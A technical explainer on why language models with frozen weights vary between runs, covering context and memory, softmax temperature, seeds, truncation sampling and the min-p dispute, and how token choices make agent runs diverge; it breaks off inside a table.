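# Why a language model with frozen weights gives different answers to the same request

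## What frozen weights fix and what they leave open

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on such models. People who ask one of them the same question twice often get different answers, even though the model usually has not changed in between.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code that uses them. During training, the model guesses the missing word in sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its guesses are close to random at first, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly, across millions of sentences, until the guesses improve. After training, the software that answers users reads the weights without changing them, and weights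 used this way are called frozen.

### From context to the next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its context is everything it receives for one step, including the provider's instructions, the conversation, any documents or tool results, and the part of its reply it has already written.

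The forward pass is the computation that leads from context to scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, set it out in stages. The model turns each token of the context into a row of numbers and recomputes those rows layer after layer. An operation called attention lets each row take in information from the tokens before it, so the row for the last token comes to reflect the whole context. Call that last row h. Every token in the vocabulary also has a row of its own, w, and an offset b, both learned in training. The score of candidate token i, its logit, is

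zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up the products. The w and b belong to the weights and stay put. Only h moves with the context.

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy customer-support model that has two numbers per row and four candidate tokens. For the context "refund order please", h is (1.0, 0.5). The table gives their scores for the four tokens, plus an added last column showing the scores the same weights would give if more text in the context moved h to (−0.5, 1.0).

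| Candidate token | w | b | Score at h = (1.0, 0.5) | Score at h = (−0.5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| `escalate_case` | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.1 |
| `ask_clarify` | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| `deny_request` | (−1.0, 0) | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

No weight differs between the two score columns, yet the leading token has gone from `lookup_order` to `ask_clarify`.

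The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks a token. It either takes the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token is added to the end of the context, and the procedure repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations, so two replies that diverge early can continue in very different ways.

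An agent adds a second loop around this one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a context, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before handing control back to the user. Codex resends the history with every request, or a condensed version once it grows too long, so the server doesn't need to keep a record of the conversation.

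The user's own words can be a small part of the context. Before the first message, Codex adds its instructions, the list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the current folder, so the same request typed in a different folder produces a different context.

### What the weights settle

When the weights are frozen, a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next person's request runs on the same ones. In exact arithmetic, the same context also always gives the same distribution over next tokens, because the forward pass is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and similar operations with no random step. Training sometimes uses dropout, which randomly zeroes some intermediate values, but Hydari and Iqbal note that standard inference (running a trained model) switches it off. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks,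 can be an exception, since other people's requests can affect the routing on a busy server.

Most deployed agents run on frozen weights, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), which attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. But *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) cites recent systems that keep updating their weights while in service. Chats can also affect a later model's weights through training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use personal-account chats to improve its models if the user has that setting on.

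The guarantees stop there, and four things that a user might take for granted are not among them.

The same question can reach the model in different contexts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, in a block of instructions that the user did not write and that Anthropic periodically revises. A question typed on Monday and again on Tuesday therefore has a different context each time, even if no notes have been saved.

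The random draw may differ too, because a sampling decoder normally uses fresh random numbers for each reply, so identical probabilities can produce different tokens. Rounding can also matter, because computers store numbers to limited precision. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reviews work in which output changed with the way the computer carried out the calculation, even though the parameters, prompt, decoding settings and random seed stayed the same.

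"Frozen" describes one particular set of weights, but a provider can replace that set with another without changing the product's name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists these silent updates among the reasons outputs change when the user has held everything else constant.

### Adapting without learning in the weights

A model with frozen weights can still behave as if it had learned something, but only because the information is in its context. When a user gives their name in a chat, for example, the name stays in the conversation, and the model can use it in a reply twenty messages later.

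For text to carry over between chats, something outside the model has to store it and put it back into the context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session with its coding agent starts with a fresh context. Information carries over through files of instructions that the user writes and files of notes that Claude writes based on the user's corrections. With the memory tool that Anthropic offers to developers, the model outputs a request to create, read or change a file, and the developer's application carries out the request and stores the file. In retrieval, software similarly searches a collection of documents and copies what it finds into the context.

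ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also change while the user is away. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of the feature in June 2026, describes a background process that updates the stored text over time, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore to say that the trip has happened. The announcement describes ChatGPT as learning from many conversations, which is fair in everyday English, but the process rewrites the memory rather than the model's weights.

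Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much context alone can improve an agent's results. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, 109 tasks, one after another, from four settings: fixing bugs in one code repository, handling files through an application's programming interface, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. In the frozen-weight condition, software placed records of earlier attempts and their outcomes in the context for later ones. The researchers scored the first sixteen attempts at each task before any experience of that task could enter the context, so any gain had to come from other tasks in the same setting.

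With the weights frozen and the best rule for choosing which records to keep, mean success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. Even without those updates, the agent was learning in the ordinary sense, and its habits changed as well. It looked fewer things up, made shorter attempts, and frequently skipped inspecting and checking the task. These results come from one model on four sets of tasks, and the size of the gain may not carry over to larger models, but they show that behaviour can change substantially while the weights stay frozen.

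### The same question on Monday and Tuesday

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and may get a different reply when they later ask what to have for lunch.

On Monday a user opens a new chat and asks, "What should I have for lunch?" The context holds the provider's instructions, Monday's date and the question. The model suggests a chicken sandwich. The user replies that they love Thai food, and the software around the model saves the line "User likes Thai food."

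On Tuesday the user opens another new chat and types the same six words. The context now holds the instructions, Tuesday's date, the saved line and the question. The forward pass computes a different h, words related to Thai dishes score higher than they did on Monday, and the reply suggests a green curry. The weights are identical on both days. If the saved line were deleted and Monday's date restored, the model would produce Monday's probabilities again, apart from rounding differences. It might still not suggest the chicken sandwich, because the decoder would sample again.

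OpenAI's *Dreaming* announcement includes real pairs of answers to the same request, one with memory and one without. When asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gave a general checklist. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and two models of flash, and recommended a particular trigger. OpenAI chose the examples and shows only one answer of each kind, so they don't measure how often memory helps. They do show that memory can change an answer, because random sampling alone is very unlikely to produce a correct list of a stranger's equipment.

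So a changed answer is not by itself evidence that the model learned anything, because chance alone can produce one. At the ordinary setting, the first column of scores in the toy model corresponds to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Two independent draws with these probabilities agree about 47% of the time (the sum of their squares), so the same weights and context would give two different tokens about 53% of the time. A user who saw `lookup_order` before lunch and `escalate_case` after it could not tell from the difference whether the weights had changed.

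Comparing the stored weights directly would give better evidence, as would holding the entire context fixed and comparing many answers from before with many from after. Even a clear shift in how often different answers appear could mean that the provider had swapped in another model or changed how its servers compute. Users of a hosted service would find either test hard to run. They rarely see the whole context, and according to OpenAI's help page on memory, the sources displayed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

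### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Arguments about whether language models are deterministic tend to go round in circles because the word has at least three uses.

An engineer who calls a model deterministic may mean that repeating the same computation on the same inputs gives the same output. These inputs must include everything that affects the output: the weights, context, decoding settings, numerical environment and state of the pseudo-random number generator, the algorithm that supplies the decoder's "random" numbers. Sampling can be deterministic in this sense. Hydari and Iqbal describe a model call as a draw from a distribution when the generator's state is not fixed, and as an ordinary function of its inputs when it is. Their script loads two copies of GPT-2, an early, small model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed (the generator's starting value). Both copies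 sample, and they should produce identical text in the specified environment.

A user more likely means that the same visible request gets the same answer. This is a much stricter requirement, because the visible request is only part of the input. The assistant in the lunch example could be perfectly repeatable in the engineer's sense and still give different answers to the same visible request.

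A tester may instead care whether the distribution of answers stays the same. When a model with frozen weights samples repeatedly from the same context with the same decoding method, individual answers vary, but in exact arithmetic the proportion of each kind of answer settles over many repetitions. The distribution can change if the decoding method or the text around the question changes, even if the question itself stays the same.

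### Where variation enters

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation in an agent into six layers, starting from the token draw and moving outward.

| Layer | What can differ | What a replay would need |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The token drawn | The same model, context, decoder and random-number state |
| Model computation and serving | The scores, through numerical routines, the other requests on the server or the model version | Control of the servers, which users of a hosted service usually lack |
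| State and context construction | The text the model receives, including memory, retrieved documents and the list of tools | A saved copy of the full context |
| Parsing and orchestration | The action that the software extracts from the output, through validation rules, retries and timeouts | The same software version, rules, application state and timing |
| Tool and environment response | What comes back from a database, a web page, a clock or a person | Recorded or simulated responses |
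| Workflow or business consequence | The outcome, such as a refund or a code change | No direct control; only tracing and measurement |

The last layer is a different kind of layer from the others because it collects their effects as they pass through an organisation. Tuesday's green curry and the gains that Mirtaheri and colleagues found with frozen weights both belong to context construction. Freezing the weights fixes one part of the second row. A seed controls only the draws in the first row, so it cannot keep a web page or a database entry from changing between two runs, or stop a request from timing out.

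## Softmax, temperature and sampling

In the toy customer-support model of Hydari and Iqbal, the four candidate tokens had the logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A decoder cannot treat these numbers as probabilities, because one is negative and they do not add up to 1. The softmax function converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential makes every result positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the results add up to 1.

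At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They total about 19.13, so `lookup_order` has probability 12.182 / 19.13 = 0.637. At any other temperature the decoder divides the logits by T first. At T = 0.5 the logits become 5, 2.7, 2 and −2, so the gaps between them double. At T = 2 they become 1.25, 0.675, 0.5 and −0.5, and the gaps halve.

Hydari and Iqbal give the probabilities at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 2. The table adds a row for 0.2 and columns for the odds of the first token against the second and for the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread.

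| T | `lookup_order` | `escalate_case` | `ask_clarify` | `deny_request` | Odds, first to second | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 314 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 10 to 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.24 |

At T = 0.2 the decoder picks `lookup_order` 99.6% of the time, but the chance of picking a different token at least once grows with the length of the reply. If 500 tokens in a row had these probabilities, the chance of picking the top token every time would be 0.99628⁵⁰⁰, or about 15.5%, which leaves about an 84.5% chance of at least one other pick. That chance would pass 50% at the 186th token.

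Some tokens in a reply are much easier to predict than others. The second half of a long word is often almost certain, while two synonyms may have nearly equal logits. A low temperature does little to separate such synonyms. If their logits differ by 0.04 and all other tokens have much lower logits, their probabilities are still about 55% and 45% at T = 0.2. A temperature of 0.2 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of randomness, such as 20%.

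### What temperature changes

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves the odds between the two:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

If token i has the higher logit, the exponent is positive at every positive temperature, so token i is always more probable. Raising the temperature reduces the most probable token's lead, and as T grows without limit the four probabilities approach 0.25 each, but their order never changes. A high temperature therefore can't make a model prefer unusual words at any single step, although people sometimes describe it that way.

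As temperature increases, the probability of a token in the middle of the ranking can rise and then fall. It rises only while the token's logit is below the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. In the toy model, the probability of `escalate_case` rises to about 0.263 near T = 3.7, then falls back towards 0.25.

Entropy, by contrast, only goes one way. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which gives 0 when one token is certain and ln 4, about 1.39, when four tokens are equally likely. To see how it responds to temperature, write β for 1/T. Substituting the softmax formula gives

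H = ln Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − β · mean(z)

where the mean again weights each logit by its probability. Differentiating with respect to β, the first term contributes mean(z) and the second contributes −mean(z) − β · Var(z), with Var(z) the variance of the logits under the same weights. The means cancel. Multiplying what remains by the derivative of β, which is −1/T², gives

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

A variance is never negative, so entropy never falls as temperature rises, and it stays constant only if all the logits are equal. In the toy model, the rate at which entropy rises with temperature is 0.68 at T = 0.2, 1.55 at 0.5, 0.56 at 1 and 0.12 at 2, so changing the temperature by 0.1 changes entropy much more near 0.5 than near 2.

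Temperature enters the calculation only after the forward pass. For a given context, the weights and logits are the same at every temperature, and setting T = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling every logit at T = 1. Changing the temperature therefore can't give the model extra knowledge or make it compute more carefully. Later logits may well differ between two replies, but only because an earlier draw put a different token into the context.

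Setting T = 1 divides the logits by 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. The formula has no upper limit on T, so 1 is a midpoint only on a slider that runs from 0 to 2. Software makers don't all use 1 as the default. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, lists settings as of July 2026: 0.6 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, and 1.0 for the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral suggests 0.15 on the pages for its models.

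The word "temperature" comes from physics. In a physical system in balance with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E / kT), where k is a constant. Replacing −E with a logit and dropping k gives softmax. Heat makes high-energy states more common, and near absolute zero the system stays in its lowest-energy state. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) and *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trace temperature scaling to a 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines by David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on an energy divided by a temperature. Starting the network hot and cooling it slowly helps it avoid settling into a poor arrangement. Language-model decoders use the same formula but usually keep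 T constant for the whole reply.

The softmax formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. As T shrinks towards zero, the probability of a single leading token approaches 1, so software that accepts a setting of 0 usually switches to greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal note that the limit and greedy decoding differ when two tokens tie exactly for first place. In the limit, each has a probability of one half, whereas greedy decoding must break the tie by a rule, typically by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

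### The draw and the seed

To sample, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, `lookup_order` covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, `escalate_case` from 0.637 to 0.839, `ask_clarify` from 0.839 to 0.981, and `deny_request` from 0.981 to 1. The decoder then takes a number u between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose stretch contains u.

The number u normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator. A very small one could multiply the previous whole number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11, and dividing each by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. If the toy model's probabilities stayed the same for four draws, the first three would return `lookup_order` and the fourth `escalate_case`. The same seed would always give the same four tokens on any computer that does the arithmetic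 correctly. Generators in real use produce much longer sequences before repeating, but the seed has the same role.

The same holds for a whole reply, so the two seeded copies of GPT-2 in Hydari and Iqbal's script should produce identical replies, even though every token is drawn at random. Both copies start with the same context and compute the same probabilities. Their random number generators are in the same state and supply the same u, so both copies draw the same token. Each copy adds that token to its context, which keeps the contexts identical, and the same process repeats for every later token.

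So sampling can be both random and repeatable. The tokens vary from one seed to another, but the same seed produces the same tokens when everything else is also the same.

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the same numbers can select different tokens. At T = 0.5, the interval for `lookup_order` extends to 0.869, so the fourth draw, 0.6875, returns `lookup_order` instead of `escalate_case`. Editing the prompt also moves the interval boundaries. If another part of the program takes one extra number from the same generator, every later draw shifts by one place. Even when all of this is controlled, rounding on a server can move a boundary slightly, and a draw that falls between its old and new positions will return a different token. A seed therefore guarantees less on a commercial service than on a controlled machine.

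Fixing the seed selects one of the replies the model could have given, but doesn't make that reply more typical or more accurate. A tester who uses only that seed learns nothing about how often the other replies occur.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, but this does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, so each complete text that begins with A has probability 0.30. B has only one continuation, so that text has probability 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore produces a text with probability 0.30, even though the text that begins with B is more likely.

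A decoder must look beyond the next token to be certain of finding the most likely text, but the number of possible continuations grows too fast to check them all. Beam search is a compromise that keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it slows generation noticeably.

"Sampling at T = 0.5" could mean rescaling the probabilities one token at a time, as language-model software does, or rescaling the probabilities of complete texts. At T = 0.5, rescaling means squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares.

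| Text | T = 1 | T = 0.5, token by token | T = 0.5, complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| B and its continuation | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.471 |
| All texts starting with A | 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.529 |

Squaring the probabilities token by token gives A 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts gives 0.09 for each of A's two continuations and 0.16 for B, so A's share is 0.18 / 0.34, or 53%. The results differ because ordinary decoding picks the first token without accounting for how thinly the probability is spread across the continuations.

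As T falls further, token-by-token sampling approaches certainty for A, while rescaling complete texts favours B below about T = 0.415 and approaches certainty for B. Temperature never reorders the tokens at one step, but it can reorder complete texts when tokens are sampled one at a time, as the middle column shows. The B text is the likeliest of the three at T = 1 and the least likely at T = 0.5. A low temperature therefore makes each token choice more predictable but doesn't reliably produce the text that is most probable at T = 1.

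The same answer can be worded in many ways, so the most likely text may not give the most likely answer. Suppose both texts that begin with A mean "yes" and the one that begins with B means "no". The most likely text then means "no", but 60% of replies sampled at T = 1 mean "yes".

### Cutting off the tail

At any point in a sentence, nearly all the tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense as the next token. Softmax still gives each of them some probability at any positive temperature, and raising the temperature quickly increases their combined share. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about a rainbow "resulting from the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", where the expected next word is "light". At T = 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, their probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%. All the tokens outside the example's six listed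 candidates together have about 0.1% at T = 1 and about 46% at T = 3.

Truncation removes this tail before the draw. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the usual truncation methods as rules for which tokens stay active. The decoder sets the probabilities of the other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from the active tokens.

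Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the toy model at T = 1 keeps `lookup_order` and `escalate_case`, whose rescaled probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24. Because k is fixed, the decoder keeps the same number of tokens whether one token has nearly all the probability or fifty are reasonable options.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 in the toy model at T = 1, the running total is 0.637 after one token, 0.839 after two and 0.981 after three, so three tokens stay. The threshold applies to the running total, not to each token's own probability.

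Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, multiplies the highest token probability by a base such as 0.1 and removes every token whose probability is below the result. At T = 1 the toy model's threshold is 0.064, and only `deny_request` falls below it. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, a base of 0.1 puts the threshold at 3.44%, just above "water" at 3.4%. After rescaling, only "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1% remain, whereas top-p at 0.9 keeps "water" and many other tokens and leaves "light" with 38.2%. For a fantasy story that stops at "The battle that ensued", the most likely token, "was", has only 11.9% at T = 3, so the threshold is much lower and min-p keeps all six listed continuations.

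Temperature can change which tokens survive. These are the numbers of survivors in the toy model when the decoder applies temperature first:

| T | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, base 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Top-k depends only on the order of the tokens, which temperature doesn't change. Under min-p, the odds formula shows that a token survives exactly when its logit is within T · ln(1/base) of the highest. This distance grows in proportion to the temperature, so a higher temperature can let more tokens through. With a base of 0.1, the distance is about 2.3 at T = 1 and 4.6 at T = 2.

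At T = 0.2 (the first row), a top-p of 0.9 leaves only `lookup_order`, because its 99.6% probability reaches the limit alone. This reduces the chance of at least one other pick in 500 draws from the earlier 84.5% to zero. Two people who both report a temperature of 0.2 may therefore see quite different amounts of variation if their top-p settings differ.

The order in which the decoder applies temperature and min-p also matters. Applying min-p before raising the temperature to 2 removes `deny_request`, whereas raising the temperature first leaves it with a probability of 0.079. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the widely used library Hugging Face Transformers scales first. According to La Rosa, llama.cpp truncates first by default. The same settings can therefore produce different distributions in the two programs.

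Some newer methods keep the same tokens at any temperature by using the logits directly. Ding and colleagues sort the logits, divide each drop between neighbours by the full range of logits and by its position in the list, and cut at the largest result. Temperature scales the drops and the range by the same factor, so the cut does not move. In the toy model, the cut falls right after `lookup_order` (0.33, against 0.05 and 0.19 for the later drops), so the method returns `lookup_order` every time, at any temperature.

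### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better answers and stories than older methods, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model Mistral 7B scored 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p at T = 0.7. At T = 1.5, it scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. People who rated short stories also seemed to prefer min-p. Reviewers for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of their highest scores, and the organisers chose it for an oral presentation.

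In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out the story raters' scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues added these scores to the final version's table after the criticism. The original analysis had also pooled all settings into one statistical test, including a top-p setting so strict that it hurt the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve separate tests on the "high diversity" settings, where min-p was supposed to do best. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level, but only one did after a correction for multiple tests.

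*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* disputes the maths results on different grounds. Min-p has an extra setting to adjust, which gives it more chances of a lucky high score. The paper's own GSM8K experiment covered nine models, each before and after instruction training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each truncation method and three seeds. When every method had the same number of settings to try and the best scores were compared, min-p did not outperform the other methods. After the prompt format was changed at the request of the min-p researchers, min-p did better on two models. Schaeffer (2025), a blog post with the same title, identifies them as versions of Google's Gemma 2.

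Much of the disagreement is about which temperatures to use when comparing methods. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues let each method use the temperature that suits it. Someone who wants the best result can avoid T = 3, so they gain little from a method that does less badly there. The story ratings fit both positions. At T = 3, min-p scored 7.57 out of 10 for quality, well above plain sampling at 6.83. At T = 1, they were almost level, at 8.02 and 7.96, and both scored higher than anything at T = 3.

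La Rosa's experiment of September 2026 supports a narrower claim for min-p. The method looks like useful protection for someone who wants a high temperature, but the evidence doesn't show that it improves answers in general. The experiment compared truncation methods on ten small and mid-sized open models, using the same questions, prompts and grading throughout. On models whose accuracy held up as temperature rose, no method beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 percentage points at T = 0.7 or 1.0. On models whose output broke down at T = 1.3, every truncation method helped, including min-p. The experiment used only 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, and its results are statistically consistent with a gain of up to 9 points on the models whose accuracy held up. It also didn't test creative writing.

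### Where the mathematics stops

Analyzing the softmax formula could not have settled that dispute, because the formula determines how probability moves between tokens when T changes, not whether the likely tokens are good ones. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of `lookup_order` from 64% to 87%, whether that is the right action for the customer or a mistake.

The best temperature also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, had small open models write scripts for managing computers. A temperature of 0.2 gave the most successes on a single attempt, while 0.6 to 0.8 did better when one success in ten attempts was enough. To see how this can happen, suppose a model always solves one of two tasks and never the other at a low temperature, but solves each 30% of the time at a higher temperature.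 On a single attempt at each task, its average success rate is 50% at the low temperature and 30% at the higher one. With ten independent attempts at each task, it still solves only one of them at the low temperature, but has a 97% chance of solving each at the higher one.

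## How single token choices lead to different runs

The decoder draws a reply one token at a time. The probability of the whole reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If every token in a 500-token reply had a probability of 0.9 when the decoder drew it, the whole reply had a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻²³.

Two runs that start from the same context rarely stay identical for long. Suppose that runs that have matched so far draw the same next token with probability 0.99. The chance that they still match after 1,000 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Half of such pairs diverge within the first 69 tokens.

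In real text, uncertainty is spread less evenly across tokens, which makes an exact match less likely for the same average agreement. If 980 of the 1,000 tokens were certain and the other 20 were 50/50 choices between two words, the average agreement would still be 99%, but the chance of an exact match would fall to 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

### How many continuations are likely

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 9.5 × 10⁹³ twenty-token continuations, most of them nonsense. Entropy gives a better idea of how many the decoder might plausibly produce. The entropy of a whole continuation is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the tokens that could have come before. Raising e to that sum gives the number of equally likely continuations that would be just as hard to predict.

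Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of maths reasoning from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B at T = 1. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Twenty steps at 0.01 give about 1.2 likely continuations, so nearly every run would write the same thing, while twenty steps at 0.672 give about 690,000. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributing almost nothing to the total. A reply therefore has long stretches where the next token is nearly fixed and occasional points where runs can diverge.

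### From a token to an action

A different token choice may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it may also change which action the software carries out, and so the result, or observation, that is added to the next context.

Suppose a customer of the toy support agent disputes a refund for order A173. Two runs begin a tool call identically, and then the decoder samples a different tool name in each. The tool calls below come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the events after them are hypothetical.

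| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token drawn at T = 1 | `lookup_order` (probability 0.637) | `escalate_case` (probability 0.202) |
| Action | Look up order A173 | Open a ticket with the reason "refund dispute" |
| Observation | Delivered last week, still refundable | Ticket opened, reply within two days |
| Next action | Pay the refund | Tell the customer to wait |

The second run never sees the delivery date, so its next context lacks the fact that led the first run to pay. From here on the runs differ in what the model has to work with as well as in the random draws. (A real tokenizer would split each tool name into several tokens, and the runs would part at the first piece that differs.)

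A small difference inside a tool call can change the rest of a run just as much. A data agent might query a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" in another. The queries are nearly identical, but every later calculation uses a different set of customers.

### Branches that rejoin

Many runs that diverge still reach the same decision. Two runs may phrase the same tool call differently, or look up an order and check the refund policy in opposite orders. Both use the same customer message, policy and database, which tend to lead to the same conclusion. The two contexts never become identical, because each keeps its own earlier tokens, but the next action can be the same.

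Two runs that have diverged can still reach the same situation after one of them reads a database, because the other can read it later. This is no longer possible once one run has sent an email, paid out money or deleted the only copy of a file. For example, if one run emails a customer's details to the wrong person, a later apology won't bring the two runs back to the same situation.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that ignores wording. It compares the actions of two independent runs from the same state s, using a program that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Each pair of actions scores 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict, and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence is the expected sum of the scores over all later steps:

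U(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the two actions at step t, d is their score, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9, two runs that contradict each other only at the first step have a total of 1, while two that contradict each other at every step forever have a total of 10. An agent that always takes equivalent actions has a total of 0, however much its phrasing varies.

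The measure pairs actions by step number, so it penalises two runs that take the same actions in a different order. It still works as a training target. When Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models to lower it, progress on tasks varied less between runs in seven of eight settings, and final progress improved in all eight.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) followed individual branches through a committee of agents that discussed a decision without random sampling. Sixteen unaltered replays reproduced every later message exactly. Fifteen replays branched at a point where the leading options were nearly tied, and in all fifteen the later text stayed different. Four led to a changed preference or decision, and three ended in a different final decision. The researchers had selected these branches, so three in fifteen is not an estimate of how often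 a branch matters in general. A branch's effect depended on how later agents, and the software that parsed their messages, used the altered text.

### Resampling from chosen positions

Researchers can find the consequential forks by keeping a finished answer up to some position and having the model write the rest again many times. If the final answers change sharply once the kept text includes a particular token, that token is a fork.

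In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested alternative tokens at every position in answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They generated one greedy answer to each question. At each position, they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

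One question involved an American actress born on a given date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the greedy answer named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Later continuations settled on her. In a maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They also estimated "survival", the chance of sampling the whole answer without picking an alternative token that sharply shifts this distribution. A shift counted as sharp if it was at least about as large as a change from 50–50 between two answers to 92–8.

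| Task | Questions with an abrupt change | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
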